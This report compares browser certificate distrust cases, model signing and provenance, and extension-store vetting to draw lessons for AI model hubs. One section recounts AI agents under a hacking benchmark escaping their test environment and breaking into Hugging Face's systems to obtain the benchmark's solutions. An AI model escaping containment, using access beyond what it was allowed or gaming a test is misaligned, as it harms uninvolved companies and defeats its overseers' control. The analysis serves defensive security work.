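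Mozilla followed with its own distrust decision for Firefox, but final removal took much longer. Almost two years after Google's announcement, Wilson (2026), in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, announced that Mozilla would delete the roots of AffirmTrust, Entrust's other brand, and end website trust in two Entrust roots. Sectigo owned those two roots by then, and Wilson directed their users to newer Sectigo roots.

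### Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock and eMudhra

On 30 May 2025 Chrome applied the same kind of cutoff to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, for certificates logged after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, a new announcement with the same title as the Entrust notice, refers to "patterns of concerning behavior" over the preceding year but, unlike that notice, does not list individual incidents. The incident reports were public, but readers had to work out which ones had counted. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned that further breaches could bring faster removal or name constraints, which limit a CA to certain domains.

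Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock lost trust through an accumulation of failures, but the eMudhra case of October 2026 was an emergency. A researcher known as Wayne reported that anyone could compute the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediates from their public certificates. These were elliptic-curve keys, in which the private key is a whole number d and the public key is a fixed point on a curve added to itself d times. When d is a random 384-bit number, no one can work it out from the public key, but eMudhra's values of d were all below 256. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered the keys and found that one was 4. An attacker with any of the six keys meant for websites could have forged a certificate for any site.

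Browser makers reacted quickly. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes a similar block that needed no browser update or restart. Apple began blocking the certificates on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Within an hour of the report, Chrome's staff had tested every CA certificate that Chrome trusts and found no other weak keys of known types.

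Certificate Transparency had probably protected browser users already. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public guide to the incident, notes that the logs contained no certificates from these intermediates, so a browser that requires certificates to be logged would have rejected a forged one. Many other programs don't check for this, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against them.

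But the routine supervision had failed badly. eMudhra created the keys in April 2025 in a key ceremony, a CA's formal procedure for generating keys. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that eMudhra admitted the error lasted 18 months and that two independent audits missed it. The industry's usual checking tools did not test for elliptic-curve keys this small. Hanno Böck (2026) recounts in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* that a contributor had proposed such a test for his key-checking tool in November 2025. Böck had also written a script that generated private keys with values up to 16, so one of eMudhra's private keys was already on his laptop. Chrome has since proposed that CAs check for weak keys before they register a certificate.

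eMudhra's answers then turned a technical failure into a loss of trust. Mozilla sent questions on 20 October and asked for a first reply within 24 hours. Three days later it still had none. *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026) relates that eMudhra blamed intense attention from social media, investors and customers, which Chrome's staff did not accept as a reason. eMudhra also argued that the reporting rules gave it 14 days for a full report.

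By then the company had decided to leave the business. In November Chrome announced that it would also refuse certificates from eMudhra's other root, G1, if they were logged after 16 November. No one had found a weak key under G1, but Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight known keys. Certificates can currently last at most 200 days, so the last G1 certificates logged by the cutoff will expire by early June 2027.

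### What made removal credible

If browser makers could only delete a CA's root certificate, they would rarely do so to a large CA, because every customer's site would fail. They now have milder measures, which makes their threats more credible.

| Measure | Effect on existing certificates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions about an incident | None | Mozilla's questions to eMudhra, October 2026 |
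| Refusing certificates logged after a set date | None; they work until they expire | Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock, eMudhra's G1 root |
| Limiting a CA to certain domains | Those for other domains fail | Held in reserve against Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock |
| Blocking an intermediate | Those it signed fail | eMudhra's weak intermediates |
| Removing a root | Those that depend on it fail | DigiNotar, eMudhra's G3 root |

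The milder measures only work in software that can apply them. Many programs outside the browser copy Mozilla's root list but ignore its separate blocklist. To protect those programs' users, Mozilla had to remove eMudhra's G3 root, which sits above the weak intermediates, even though this would cut those users off from some servers until the servers changed certificates. The removal still did not protect everyone. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* warns that some Mac command-line tools, including the one programmers use to fetch code, could still accept the bad certificates until a later software update. If model runtimes ever share a list of distrusted publishers, they will have the same problem unless they all support the same range of penalties.

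Public evidence also helped browser makers act together. Wayne supported the eMudhra report by using each of the eight private keys to sign a short message, which anyone could verify with free software. Within five days, 83 people were following Mozilla's *eMudhra* case file, where eMudhra's staff had to respond in front of customers and competitors. Entrust's record was just as public, so a CA could dispute Google's judgement but would have struggled to argue that Google had invented the incidents.

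The financial consequences of distrust can go well beyond the certificate business. Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, reports that eMudhra's shares fell 40% in two days, though certificates accounted for only 1% of its revenue. The drop followed both the disclosure of the flaw and the browsers' response, so it doesn't measure the effect of distrust alone. It still gives other CAs a reason to take their small certificate units seriously.

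Browsers could remove CAs only because websites could get certificates elsewhere. A certificate from one CA works the same as one from another, and visitors do not notice the change. Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015, and software can obtain one in under a minute. Swapping one AI model for another is harder, because the replacement will give different answers and a firm may have to repeat its testing and fine-tuning. A model hub that removed a popular publisher would therefore disrupt that publisher's users more than Chrome disrupted Entrust's customers.

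Even with certificates, an easy switch takes preparation. Taiwan's government relied on Chunghwa Telecom for its websites' certificates, but it learned of Google's plans early. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Government had Proactively Deploys Dual Certificate Mechanism* describes how the government began adding second certificates from other domestic CAs in March 2025, two months before the public announcement. If Chrome rejected one certificate, a site could switch to the other. eMudhra's customers had far less warning. A single group of users in the United States held about 30,800 certificates under the G3 root and had just begun replacing them with certificates from G1 when Chrome set a cutoff for G1 too.

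## Vouching for model publishers, fine-tunes and evaluators

A CA vouches for only one narrow fact about a website. Someone who vouches for an AI model could be vouching for its origin (who published it), its lineage (which models, data and conversions went into the file) or its behaviour (what it will do when someone runs it). Some of these are much harder to prove than others. Existing tools can prove origin nearly as well as a certificate proves control of a domain. Proving lineage requires records that hardly anyone keeps yet. A signature on a claim about behaviour proves only who made the claim.

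### How a publisher signs a model

A model is usually distributed as a folder containing the weights, configuration files, a tokeniser that cuts text into pieces, and often a template that formats conversations for the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format for signing the whole folder, OpenSSF Model Signing. The publisher lists every file with its hash, signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file (OpenSSF, 2025). If anyone changes a single byte of a listed file, its hash no longer matches the list.

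The publisher can sign with a private key of its own or use Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. *Sentry* (2025), a research paper on checking model files, describes how Sigstore combines a login, a signature and a public log. In practice this takes four steps:

1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as the company that runs its email accounts.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and soon expires, so the publisher has no long-lived key for a thief to steal.
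3. The publisher signs the list of files, and the signature goes into a transparency log.
4. The user's software recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and the log, and compares the signer's identity with the one the user expected.

Google (2025) recommends Sigstore because the log rules out "split-view attacks", in which one victim receives a different model from everybody else.

The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to supply both the identity they expect to have signed the model and the provider that vouches for that identity. A browser takes the expected name from the address bar, but someone who downloads a Qwen model has to find out which account Alibaba signs with. If they copy it from the model's page on the hub, they are still trusting the hub.

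Publishers also often sign only some of a model's files, such as the weights, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). An attacker can then change the model's input by altering a template, while the signature on the weights remains valid. Signing the entire folder and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack in that paper, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

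### Who checks signatures today

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format, reports that Google is prototyping it on Kaggle, Google's hub for data and models. Hugging Face documents a different method, in which uploaders sign each change to a repository with GPG, an older signing program. No large hub appears to require signatures from every uploader.

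Far fewer parties check signatures than create them. OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature when the model reaches a hub, when someone deploys it and when it becomes an input to another model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that checking at deployment "remains manual". Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, a widely used program for running models across many servers. KServe requests a model from a hub or storage service by a name that could later point to a different file, and it does not verify the file it receives. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe refuse a model whose hash or signature is wrong, and the project was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. Red Hat, a business software company, ships a separate checker, but it covers only workloads that an administrator has marked. Ollama and llama.cpp show no sign of checking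 signatures by default.

The time hashing takes is a weak excuse for not verifying models. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added as much as 53%. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to sign and verify models of a terabyte or more at every stage of their lifecycle, since every fine-tune and quantisation needs new hashes and a new signature. The two findings are compatible, because the network is the slow part of a download and the processor can hash while it waits for data. A hub or a runtime usually has that waiting time, but a developer who saves a new version every hour doesn't.

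### Borrowed and recycled names

An impostor can sign a model with a valid signature, just as a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a misspelling of a bank's domain name. *What enables malicious models?*, a blog post that summarises another researcher's work, describes how easy it is to impersonate an organisation on Hugging Face. Any user can create an organisation under any name and invite engineers to join it. The invitation comes from Hugging Face's domain, so it looks official, and engineers who accept may give the impostor access to their repositories. The site's font also makes some characters, such as 1 and l, hard to tell apart.

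An account name can also pass to a new owner. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that a stranger could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a new model at the old address. Software that referred to the model by name would then fetch the replacement. Unit 42 used this method to run its own code through the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A signature check would have caught the swap if the original developer had signed its models and the catalogues had recorded who signed them.

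Ordinary software has the same weakness. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, recounts how the researcher Alex Birsan got into Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations in 2021 by publishing packages with the same names as their private ones but higher version numbers. The companies' systems installed the public copies. McCann argues that Sigstore alone would not stop this, because its log records who signed a package but not which site delivered it. He proposes that the publisher sign the package, the site add a second signature, and the customer's software restrict which site may supply which names. McCann's company develops such a system, but it is fairly easy to check his comparison of eight package ecosystems, none of which enforces all of these measures.

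Checking domain control looks like an easier first step for model hubs. A CA makes an applicant prove control of a domain before it issues a certificate. A hub could ask for the same proof from anyone who wants to register an organisation called Alibaba, display the domain beside the name, and never release a name for reuse. These measures would not help if an attacker deceived a real publisher's staff. McCann mentions the backdoor that someone inserted into xz, a compression program, in 2024, where the packages carried proper signatures.

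### What the July 2026 break-in touched

Anyone who relies on a model hub to identify a model's publisher also relies on the hub's security. In July 2026, a group of AI agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, and the company had reduced their refusals for the test. OpenAI's later technical report attributes the intrusion mainly to the prototype. The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must find and exploit software flaws. They escaped through an unknown flaw in a program that fetched software packages, guessed that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and went to get them.

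Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the company's detailed timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The agents got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets. One trick made it return files from its own machine, including passwords and access tokens, and another made it run the agents' code. The recovered record contains about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary that follows the companies' corrections to their accounts.

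| Part of Hugging Face | What the company found |
|---|---|
| Public models and demonstration apps | No evidence of tampering |
| Customers' datasets | Agents accessed five, whose names and files suggest a link to the benchmark |
| Records of searches on the dataset server | Agents read some |
| An internal database, credentials and production clusters | Agents got in; no sign of bulk copying, and no database writes from the machines examined |
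| Source code | Agents reached a small set of repositories and gained permission to write; no unauthorised change shipped |
| Published software packages and container images | Verified clean |

Hugging Face published its first disclosure, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whether the agents had reached customers' data. The later findings are reassuring about the models themselves, but they rest largely on the company's own logs. The commentary also points out that finding no unauthorised package does not mean the agents lacked write access. A firm that downloaded a model on 12 July had to take Hugging Face's word that it was genuine. Comparing the file with a hash on the same site would have added little, because an intruder with enough access could change both. If the publisher had signed the model elsewhere, the firm could have checked it independently.

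That is a good reason to be careful about how hubs introduce signing. In OpenSSF's design, the hub acts as the identity provider. It confirms who the uploader is, obtains the certificate from Sigstore, signs the model during the upload and displays a "signed" status. This is convenient and probably the only way to get millions of hobbyists to sign anything, but an intruder who controlled the hub's login system could sign a model as Alibaba. Alibaba might notice the entry in the public log, although Cloudflare missed twelve unauthorised certificates for one of its addresses. OpenSSF lets users verify a signature in a notebook on the hub or with a program on their own machine, but only the program would help if the hub could not be trusted.

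McCann's two signatures offer better protection, but he assumes that nobody compromises a company's private package server, which stores its own signing key. At Hugging Face, one of the secrets the agents reached contained 136 keys. Someone who stole a hub's signing key could forge the hub's signature but not the publisher's. Publishers of widely used models should therefore sign them before uploading, under an identity the hub does not control, and post that identity on their own websites, where browsers already check the certificate. For hobbyists, a signature from the hub is still better than no signature. These measures would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face.

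### Recording what went into a model

Even a perfect signature doesn't show what went into a model, so people usually look for that in the model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that these cards fail the people who build on a model. The study examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a card, compared with 66.4% of all public models in a count by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. Safety-related content was present for 75.2% of the 500, but the study found it of little practical use. A typical card warns that the model may generate harmful text, without listing the tests the developer ran or describing what made the safeguards fail.

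Their second complaint is about what they call hidden heritage. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or let another model grade its answers. The new model can pick up the older one's refusal habits or flaws, and the model card seldom mentions it. A firm that discovers a fault in one model therefore can't tell which others share it. User demand has not fixed this, since the number of downloads was almost unrelated to how thorough the documentation was, and which company wrote the card mattered more.

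Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that covers a model's ancestors, how its developer trained its safety behaviour, and how it performed in named tests. They would also tie the developer's rules on acceptable use into the licence, because only 21.2% of the cards mentioned such rules and the common open-source licences leave little room for them. The card would help honest developers give useful information, but it would not expose dishonest ones because developers would still write their own cards. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe existing cards as "self-declared statements", and this would also be true of the standard card.

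An AI bill of materials lists a model's components in a form that software can read, including the base model, the datasets, the programs and the settings. To make the list trustworthy, someone other than the developer has to record it while the training happens. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, use hardware for this:

1. A recording program hashes everything that goes into a training step.
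2. The step runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code it ran.
3. The program hashes the result and signs a record of the inputs, the process and the output.
4. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, so the records form a chain back to the original data.
5. The records go into an append-only log, which a user can check without trusting the hub or the company that rented out the machines.

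When Atlas's designers used it to record the fine-tuning of two fairly small models, the recording slowed training by less than 8%. They acknowledge that support for this kind of proof is patchy on graphics processors, where nearly all large-model training happens.

AIBoMGen needs no special hardware. A developer submits data and settings to a shared training service, which runs an approved program and signs the bill of materials itself. Because developers can't run their own code on the service, they can't easily make it record false information. But the prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks, and people who fine-tune language models constantly write their own code. Users must also trust whoever runs the service, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency back the operator. Either system would have to grow considerably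 before it could record how an ordinary model on Hugging Face was made.

### A signed model passes through four pairs of hands

Suppose Alibaba signs Qwen3.8-27B. The law firm from the earlier example trains an adapter on its Portuguese contracts, a hobbyist merges the result with another model, and a stranger quantises the merged model for laptops, each signing what they publish.

| Step | What a user can verify | What the user must take on trust |
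|---|---|---|
| Alibaba releases the base model | These are the files Alibaba signed | The training data |
| The firm adds an adapter | The base is unchanged and the adapter came from the firm | That the firm trained it only on contracts |
| The hobbyist merges two models | The hobbyist signed the result; the arithmetic too, if both parents and the recipe are public | The history of the other parent |
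| The stranger quantises the merge | The stranger signed the file | That the file came from the merge at all |

The adapter is a small set of extra numbers loaded on top of Alibaba's model, and it can remove the model's refusals. Alibaba's files have not changed, so their signature still verifies, but a runtime that then reports "signed by Alibaba" misleads its user. To avoid this, the runtime would have to check and name every file it loads.

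A merge changes the weights, so Alibaba's signature no longer matches them. In the simplest kind, each new weight is a weighted average of two old ones, (1 − α)A + αB, with α fixed between 0 and 1. Anyone with both parent models, α and the same software can repeat the calculation. If the hobbyist doesn't specify all of these, others can't verify that the merged model came from Alibaba's, and later signatures can't fix that.

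Quantisation should be just as easy to repeat, since it needs no secret data. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp uses, and was able to assess 198. For 148, an outsider could obtain the source weights and other data needed for the conversion, but none recorded enough about the software and machine used for an outsider to recreate the file exactly from that record. The format has no field for this information. By comparison, more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, come out identical when an outsider rebuilds them.

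The difficulty comes from rounding. A quantiser divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number. Each block has one scale, and a weight is roughly its number times that scale. The quantiser searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation and round once, while others round twice. This can change which scale the search picks, so two honest people can end up with different files.

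Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four Qwen repositories that had published their ingredients. Using just the information on the cards, they reproduced none of the files at the popular 4-bit setting. They reproduced seven of the eight exactly on an ordinary PC processor after adding only the compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network. A single compiler setting also made the output identical on every platform they tested, while making the model's predictions only 0.06% worse on a standard measure. llama.cpp does not use this setting by default, and changing that would probably do more to help establish the lineage of laptop models than any new signing scheme.

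Accepting a file that is merely close won't do. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random and stay within the range of honest differences, and a targeted edit escaped their statistical test altogether. Once the output is exactly repeatable, a user can save time by recomputing randomly chosen pieces. If m of the N pieces are altered, k checks will find at least one with a probability of about

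1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

If one piece in a thousand has been altered, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detecting the change. An attacker who needs to alter only one piece could still escape detection, so somebody should recompute the whole file for important models.

The stranger's signature doesn't reduce this work, because a quantiser who adds a backdoor can sign the file as easily as an honest one. Exact recomputation can also miss an attack. Researchers have shown that the maker of the full-precision weights can make harmful behaviour appear only after an honest quantisation, in which case the user would recompute the same dangerous file and find that it matches.

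### Could evaluators be admitted like certificate authorities?

That last case concerns behaviour, which someone has to test. Several bodies already do this, including the UK's AISI and the non-profit METR. In principle, a hub or regulator could keep a list of approved evaluators, accept only their reports and remove those that do poor work, much as Chrome does with CAs.

CAs and evaluators make very different claims, though. A CA certifies that an applicant controlled a domain at a particular time. The domain's owner knows whether this is true, and outsiders can often prove a mistake conclusively, as Wayne did with eMudhra's keys. An evaluator who reports that a model refuses to help with ransomware is summarising its answers to a limited set of prompts under particular settings. If someone later gets ransomware out of the model, the evaluator missed something but may not have been careless.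 AISI's testers overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by trying again, so an honest evaluator who asked each question only once would have reported that the model was safer than AISI found.

An evaluation result can also stop being valid within minutes, since fine-tuning on ten hostile examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training. An evaluator can list the hash of every file it tested, so that software can detect when a report covers a different version. But almost every derivative would fail that comparison, including the harmless ones, and a hub that gains thousands of repositories a day can't have them all evaluated again. It makes sense for a bank to require a matching report before approving a model, but a hub that required one for every upload would shut out nearly everyone.

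An evaluation should stay useful for longer if the evaluator removes the model's refusals before measuring how much it can help an attacker, because the report would then already cover a later fine-tune that strips the safeguards. This follows from how open weights work and has no counterpart among CAs. The result would still become outdated, since cheap additions can improve a finished model considerably, as Davidson and colleagues found.

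The root programs' attention to conduct could carry over to evaluators. Entrust lost its place because of late reports and unkept promises, without evidence that it had forged a certificate. An approving body could require evaluators to publish the hashes of the files, the number of attempts at each task, who paid, and corrections within a fixed time. Breaches of such rules can be proved, unlike bad judgement. Open weights also help, because a rival can run the same test on exactly the same model and publish a different answer. OpenAI's July statement is a modest precedent for disclosure. In it, OpenAI promised that METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, would publish the terms of their engagement and the scope of their investigation along with the findings.

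The Hugging Face break-in suggests another entry requirement. Anyone who approves evaluators for hacking tests should inspect their isolation and monitoring before reading their reports. The break-in began as a safety evaluation, with some safeguards switched off so that the models would show their full ability. A careless evaluator can damage companies that have no dealings with it, unlike a CA, whose mistakes endanger people who rely on its certificates.

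ISO/IEC 42006, an international accreditation standard from 2025, sets requirements for firms that audit and certify how organisations manage their AI systems. A firm can meet it and still know little about testing whether a model will help an attacker. An audit of a developer's management would also reveal little about what other people do to its models after release. Independent auditors have long checked CAs too, but two audits missed eMudhra's weak keys. A register of approved AI auditors would be more useful if it listed the later incidents that each auditor had failed to foresee in its reports.

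## What browser extension stores check and what they miss

A root program supervises a few companies and can spend months on each. An extension store is the closer precedent for a model hub because it has to judge a huge number of small programs, mostly by developers it has never dealt with. In December 2025, the Chrome Web Store had nearly 200,000 active extensions, Mozilla's store had under 57,000 and Microsoft's Edge store had under 28,000, according to *Two Heads are Better Than One* by Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass. Turnover is also high. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that Chrome's store gained about 2,700 extensions a month and lost about 3,800 between mid-2020 and early 2023.

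### What an extension can do

An extension is a package of web code, mostly JavaScript, with a file called the manifest in which the developer declares what the extension will use. Most extensions have a service worker, content scripts, or both. The service worker runs in the background and can call the browser's special functions, such as those for cookies or downloads, if the manifest lists them. Content scripts run inside the pages the user opens.

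Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It's not Easy*, give a sample manifest with these entries:

| Entry in the manifest | What the extension can then do |
|---|---|
| "downloads" permission | Save files to the user's computer |
| "history" permission | Read and alter the list of pages the user has visited |
| Host permission for example.com | Send requests to that one site from the background |
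| Content script for all addresses | Read and change every page the user opens |

The fourth entry gives the extension access to the user's webmail and bank account, but someone who noticed only the third would think the extension was confined to one site.

Permissions are a poor guide to a developer's intentions, because an ad blocker and a spying tool need much the same access. Hsu and colleagues found that malicious extensions requested a median of four special functions and harmless ones requested one, but the two groups mostly used the same functions. Malicious extensions were less likely to request access to all sites in a single entry. Many listed Google's addresses one by one instead, and a quarter of them named at least 198 addresses. Hsu and colleagues suspect the developers wanted to avoid the closer review that an all-sites request triggers.

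### How Chrome's store reviews an extension

Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) describes the company's checks, and Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, summarise the rules behind them. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer opens an account and uploads the package. The rules require them to request as few permissions as possible and forbid disguised code and near-duplicate extensions.
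2. Google's machine-learning systems look for suspicious behaviour.
3. A member of staff examines the images, the description and the published policies. Depending on the results so far, Google may go on to a deeper review of the code.
4. The store distributes the package with a signed header for the browser to check.
5. As developers update their extensions, Google periodically compares what published extensions do with what their developers said they would do. It also pays outside researchers who report threats.
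6. If Google finds a severe risk, it removes the extension from the store and disables it in every browser that has it.

According to this account, a person always looks at what the public will see but reads the code only in some cases. The signature in step 4 is not evidence that an extension behaves well, just as a signature on a model is not evidence that the model does.

Removing an extension from the store and disabling installed copies are separate decisions. Since version 117, Chrome has disabled extensions labelled as malware, but it may only warn users about extensions removed for other reasons. When Google and Microsoft removed extensions that had spied on users over seven years, Windows Central's *Millions of users were unknowingly tracked* warned readers that installed copies would remain, although a browser update might block them. In February 2026, Microsoft enabled Edge to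 revoke malicious extensions that users had installed from outside its store, according to Microsoft's *Adding protection against malicious sideloaded extensions* (2025).

### Why Manifest V3 forbids remotely hosted code

A reviewer can only examine what is in the submitted package. Under Chrome's older rules, an extension could fetch a script from the developer's server and run it, so a developer could get a harmless package approved and then put a harmful script on the server.

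Moreno and colleagues found 12 popular extensions that used Google Tag Manager, a tool that websites use to load analytics code, to fetch a disguised script from Google's cloud storage. The script looked up the user's country. If it was the United States, the script began sending out every web address the user visited, encoded so that the traffic was hard to read. A reviewer who tested one of these extensions from another country would have seen no spying.

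Manifest V3, which Google released in November 2020, requires developers to put all of an extension's code in its package. The code that runs is then the code a reviewer approved, at least until the next update, and investigators can examine it later if something goes wrong. Critics thought Google also wanted to hinder ad blockers, according to Computing's *Google underplaying risk of compromised extensions to Chrome*.

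The rule blocks one method of attack but not others. An extension can still download data and act on it, and harmful code can stay inactive in the package until a certain date or a signal from a server. Excluding extensions that replace the new-tab page, 40% of those Google had removed as malware by March 2024 already used Manifest V3. Security Boulevard's *The hidden dangers of browser extensions* (2024), which reads as a security vendor's account of its own research, describes test extensions that followed the new rules and could still steal passwords and copy video calls. The store stopped accepting extensions under the old rules in January 2022, but in September 2025 still only 76.8% of those on offer had switched.

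### Months or years before removal

Hsu and colleagues used ChromeStats, an independent archive that has copied the Chrome Web Store daily since July 2020, to study 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware up to May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. For one extension, TeleApp, the gap was eight and a half years. The average is a minimum for how long these extensions were harmful, because some may have been harmful before their last update.

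User ratings were little help in spotting malicious extensions. About half of these extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median score of almost 5 out of 5, about the same as harmless extensions.

Moreno and colleagues collected their own data by visiting the store every day from March 2020 to March 2024. They gathered 366,617 extensions and recorded the label Google gives each extension it takes down. Malware stayed up for a median of 282 days. Only 13% of all removed extensions, including those that broke minor rules, were gone within a month. The malware median is lower than Hsu and colleagues' average partly because a few cases like TeleApp raise the average.

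Both studies start with extensions that had already passed review. Neither could count the uploads that Google rejected, so they show how slowly the store corrects its mistakes but not how many it makes. Google says review stops the overwhelming majority of bad extensions before publication, but outsiders cannot check this.

### Near-copies of extensions already removed

Some of the delay looks avoidable. Moreno and colleagues reasoned that if Google has removed one extension, others that behave almost identically probably break the same rule. Their program lists the functions each extension calls by reading the code and running it in a sealed environment. A language model then turns each list into 768 numbers, and the program groups extensions whose numbers are close together.

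The program found 6,444 groups in which Google had removed at least one member. They contained 100,957 extensions:

| What had happened by March 2024 | Extensions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google had removed it | 72,699 | 72% |
| The developer had withdrawn it | 11,237 | 11% |
| It was still in the store | 17,021 | 17% |

About 86% of the 100,957 extensions were near-copies published later than the earliest removed member of their group. Moreno and colleagues concluded that the store had no rule to block lookalikes. A small example from Hsu and colleagues supports this. Nine screenshot extensions had identical background code, and Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime.

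The 17,021 extensions are only suspects, and the number of dangerous ones still on offer was probably far lower. In a test on 220 pairs of extensions, the program correctly judged whether the two were similar 83% of the time. One group of 878 apps for public display screens contained 717 of the suspects, and Moreno and colleagues found it hard to say whether these broke any rule. Most extensions in the largest groups were wallpapers that replace the new-tab page, which the store bans mainly as clutter. The evidence that Google was slow to recognise copies is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the exact count.

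Google was also lenient with developers. Its policy is to suspend accounts after repeated violations, but 663 of the 6,156 publishers with more than one removed extension still had suspect extensions in the store.

### Why trained detectors lose accuracy

Rosenzweig and colleagues tested whether software could do more of the vetting. They trained three detectors on 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and 63,598 presumed harmless. One detector used the code, another used details such as the number of files and the developer's other extensions, and the third used both. The third detector correctly classified 98% of the extensions held back from training.

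The researchers then removed all 2023 malware from the training data and repeated the test. The detectors still did well on older malware but missed between 54% and 79% of the malware from 2023. In the first test, the training data had included extensions from the same year as those in the test, so the detectors had been trained on similar ones. A store doesn't have this advantage, because it has to judge new uploads using only what it learned from earlier ones.

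Researchers call this concept drift. Attackers and ordinary developers both change their methods. When Manifest V3 arrived, the combined detector had not been trained on any malicious extensions built for it, and it caught only 9 of the 58 that appeared in 2021. The words that indicated malware also changed. For example, "wallpaper" was among the five most useful clues from 2020 to 2022, but not afterwards. Keeping the detector current takes modest but regular work. Rosenzweig and colleagues got the most improvement for the effort by having a person label the 15 extensions it had classified with the least confidence each month, then retraining it on them.

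Even at its laboratory accuracy, the combined detector would raise many false alarms, because malicious extensions are rare. It caught 95.4% of malicious extensions and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. If 500 of the 100,000 extensions in a store were malicious, it would catch 477 of them and flag about 1,300 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. Someone would have to check every flagged extension, and Rosenzweig and colleagues sometimes needed several hours for one.

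The researchers checked 200 of the extensions that all three detectors had flagged and found real malware. In May 2024, they reported 40 extensions to Google, which had 11 million users in total. By September 2025, Google had removed 17, developers had updated another 17, and 6 were unchanged.

Antivirus products are little help in finding malicious extensions. Moreno and colleagues looked up 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with more than 70 antivirus products. They found that 95% had never been submitted, which leaves open whether the products would have detected them. Rosenzweig and colleagues submitted all 7,140 of their known malicious extensions, and the products together flagged only 293, about 4%. Part of the reason may be that Google mislabelled some extensions. When Moreno and colleagues inspected 90 popular extensions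 that had never been submitted to VirusTotal, they could find no clear reason for the malware label on 29.

### Removals that do not reach other stores

Chrome and Edge are built on the same open-source browser, so a developer can publish nearly the same extension in both stores. Chaudhry and colleagues used ChromeStats to match 6,000 such pairs, picked out those whose Chrome version Google had removed for malware, and compared the code. They then read and ran the closest matches, and confirmed malicious behaviour in 13 Edge extensions, 11 of which were still available in March 2025. Those 11 had almost 134,000 users and had stayed up for an average of 551 days after Google removed their Chrome counterparts.

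One extension was a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days it sent the user's Facebook cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in, to an outside server. Google removed the Chrome version in August 2024. The developer then updated the Edge version twice without removing the code that stole the cookies, and it remained available for more than a year.

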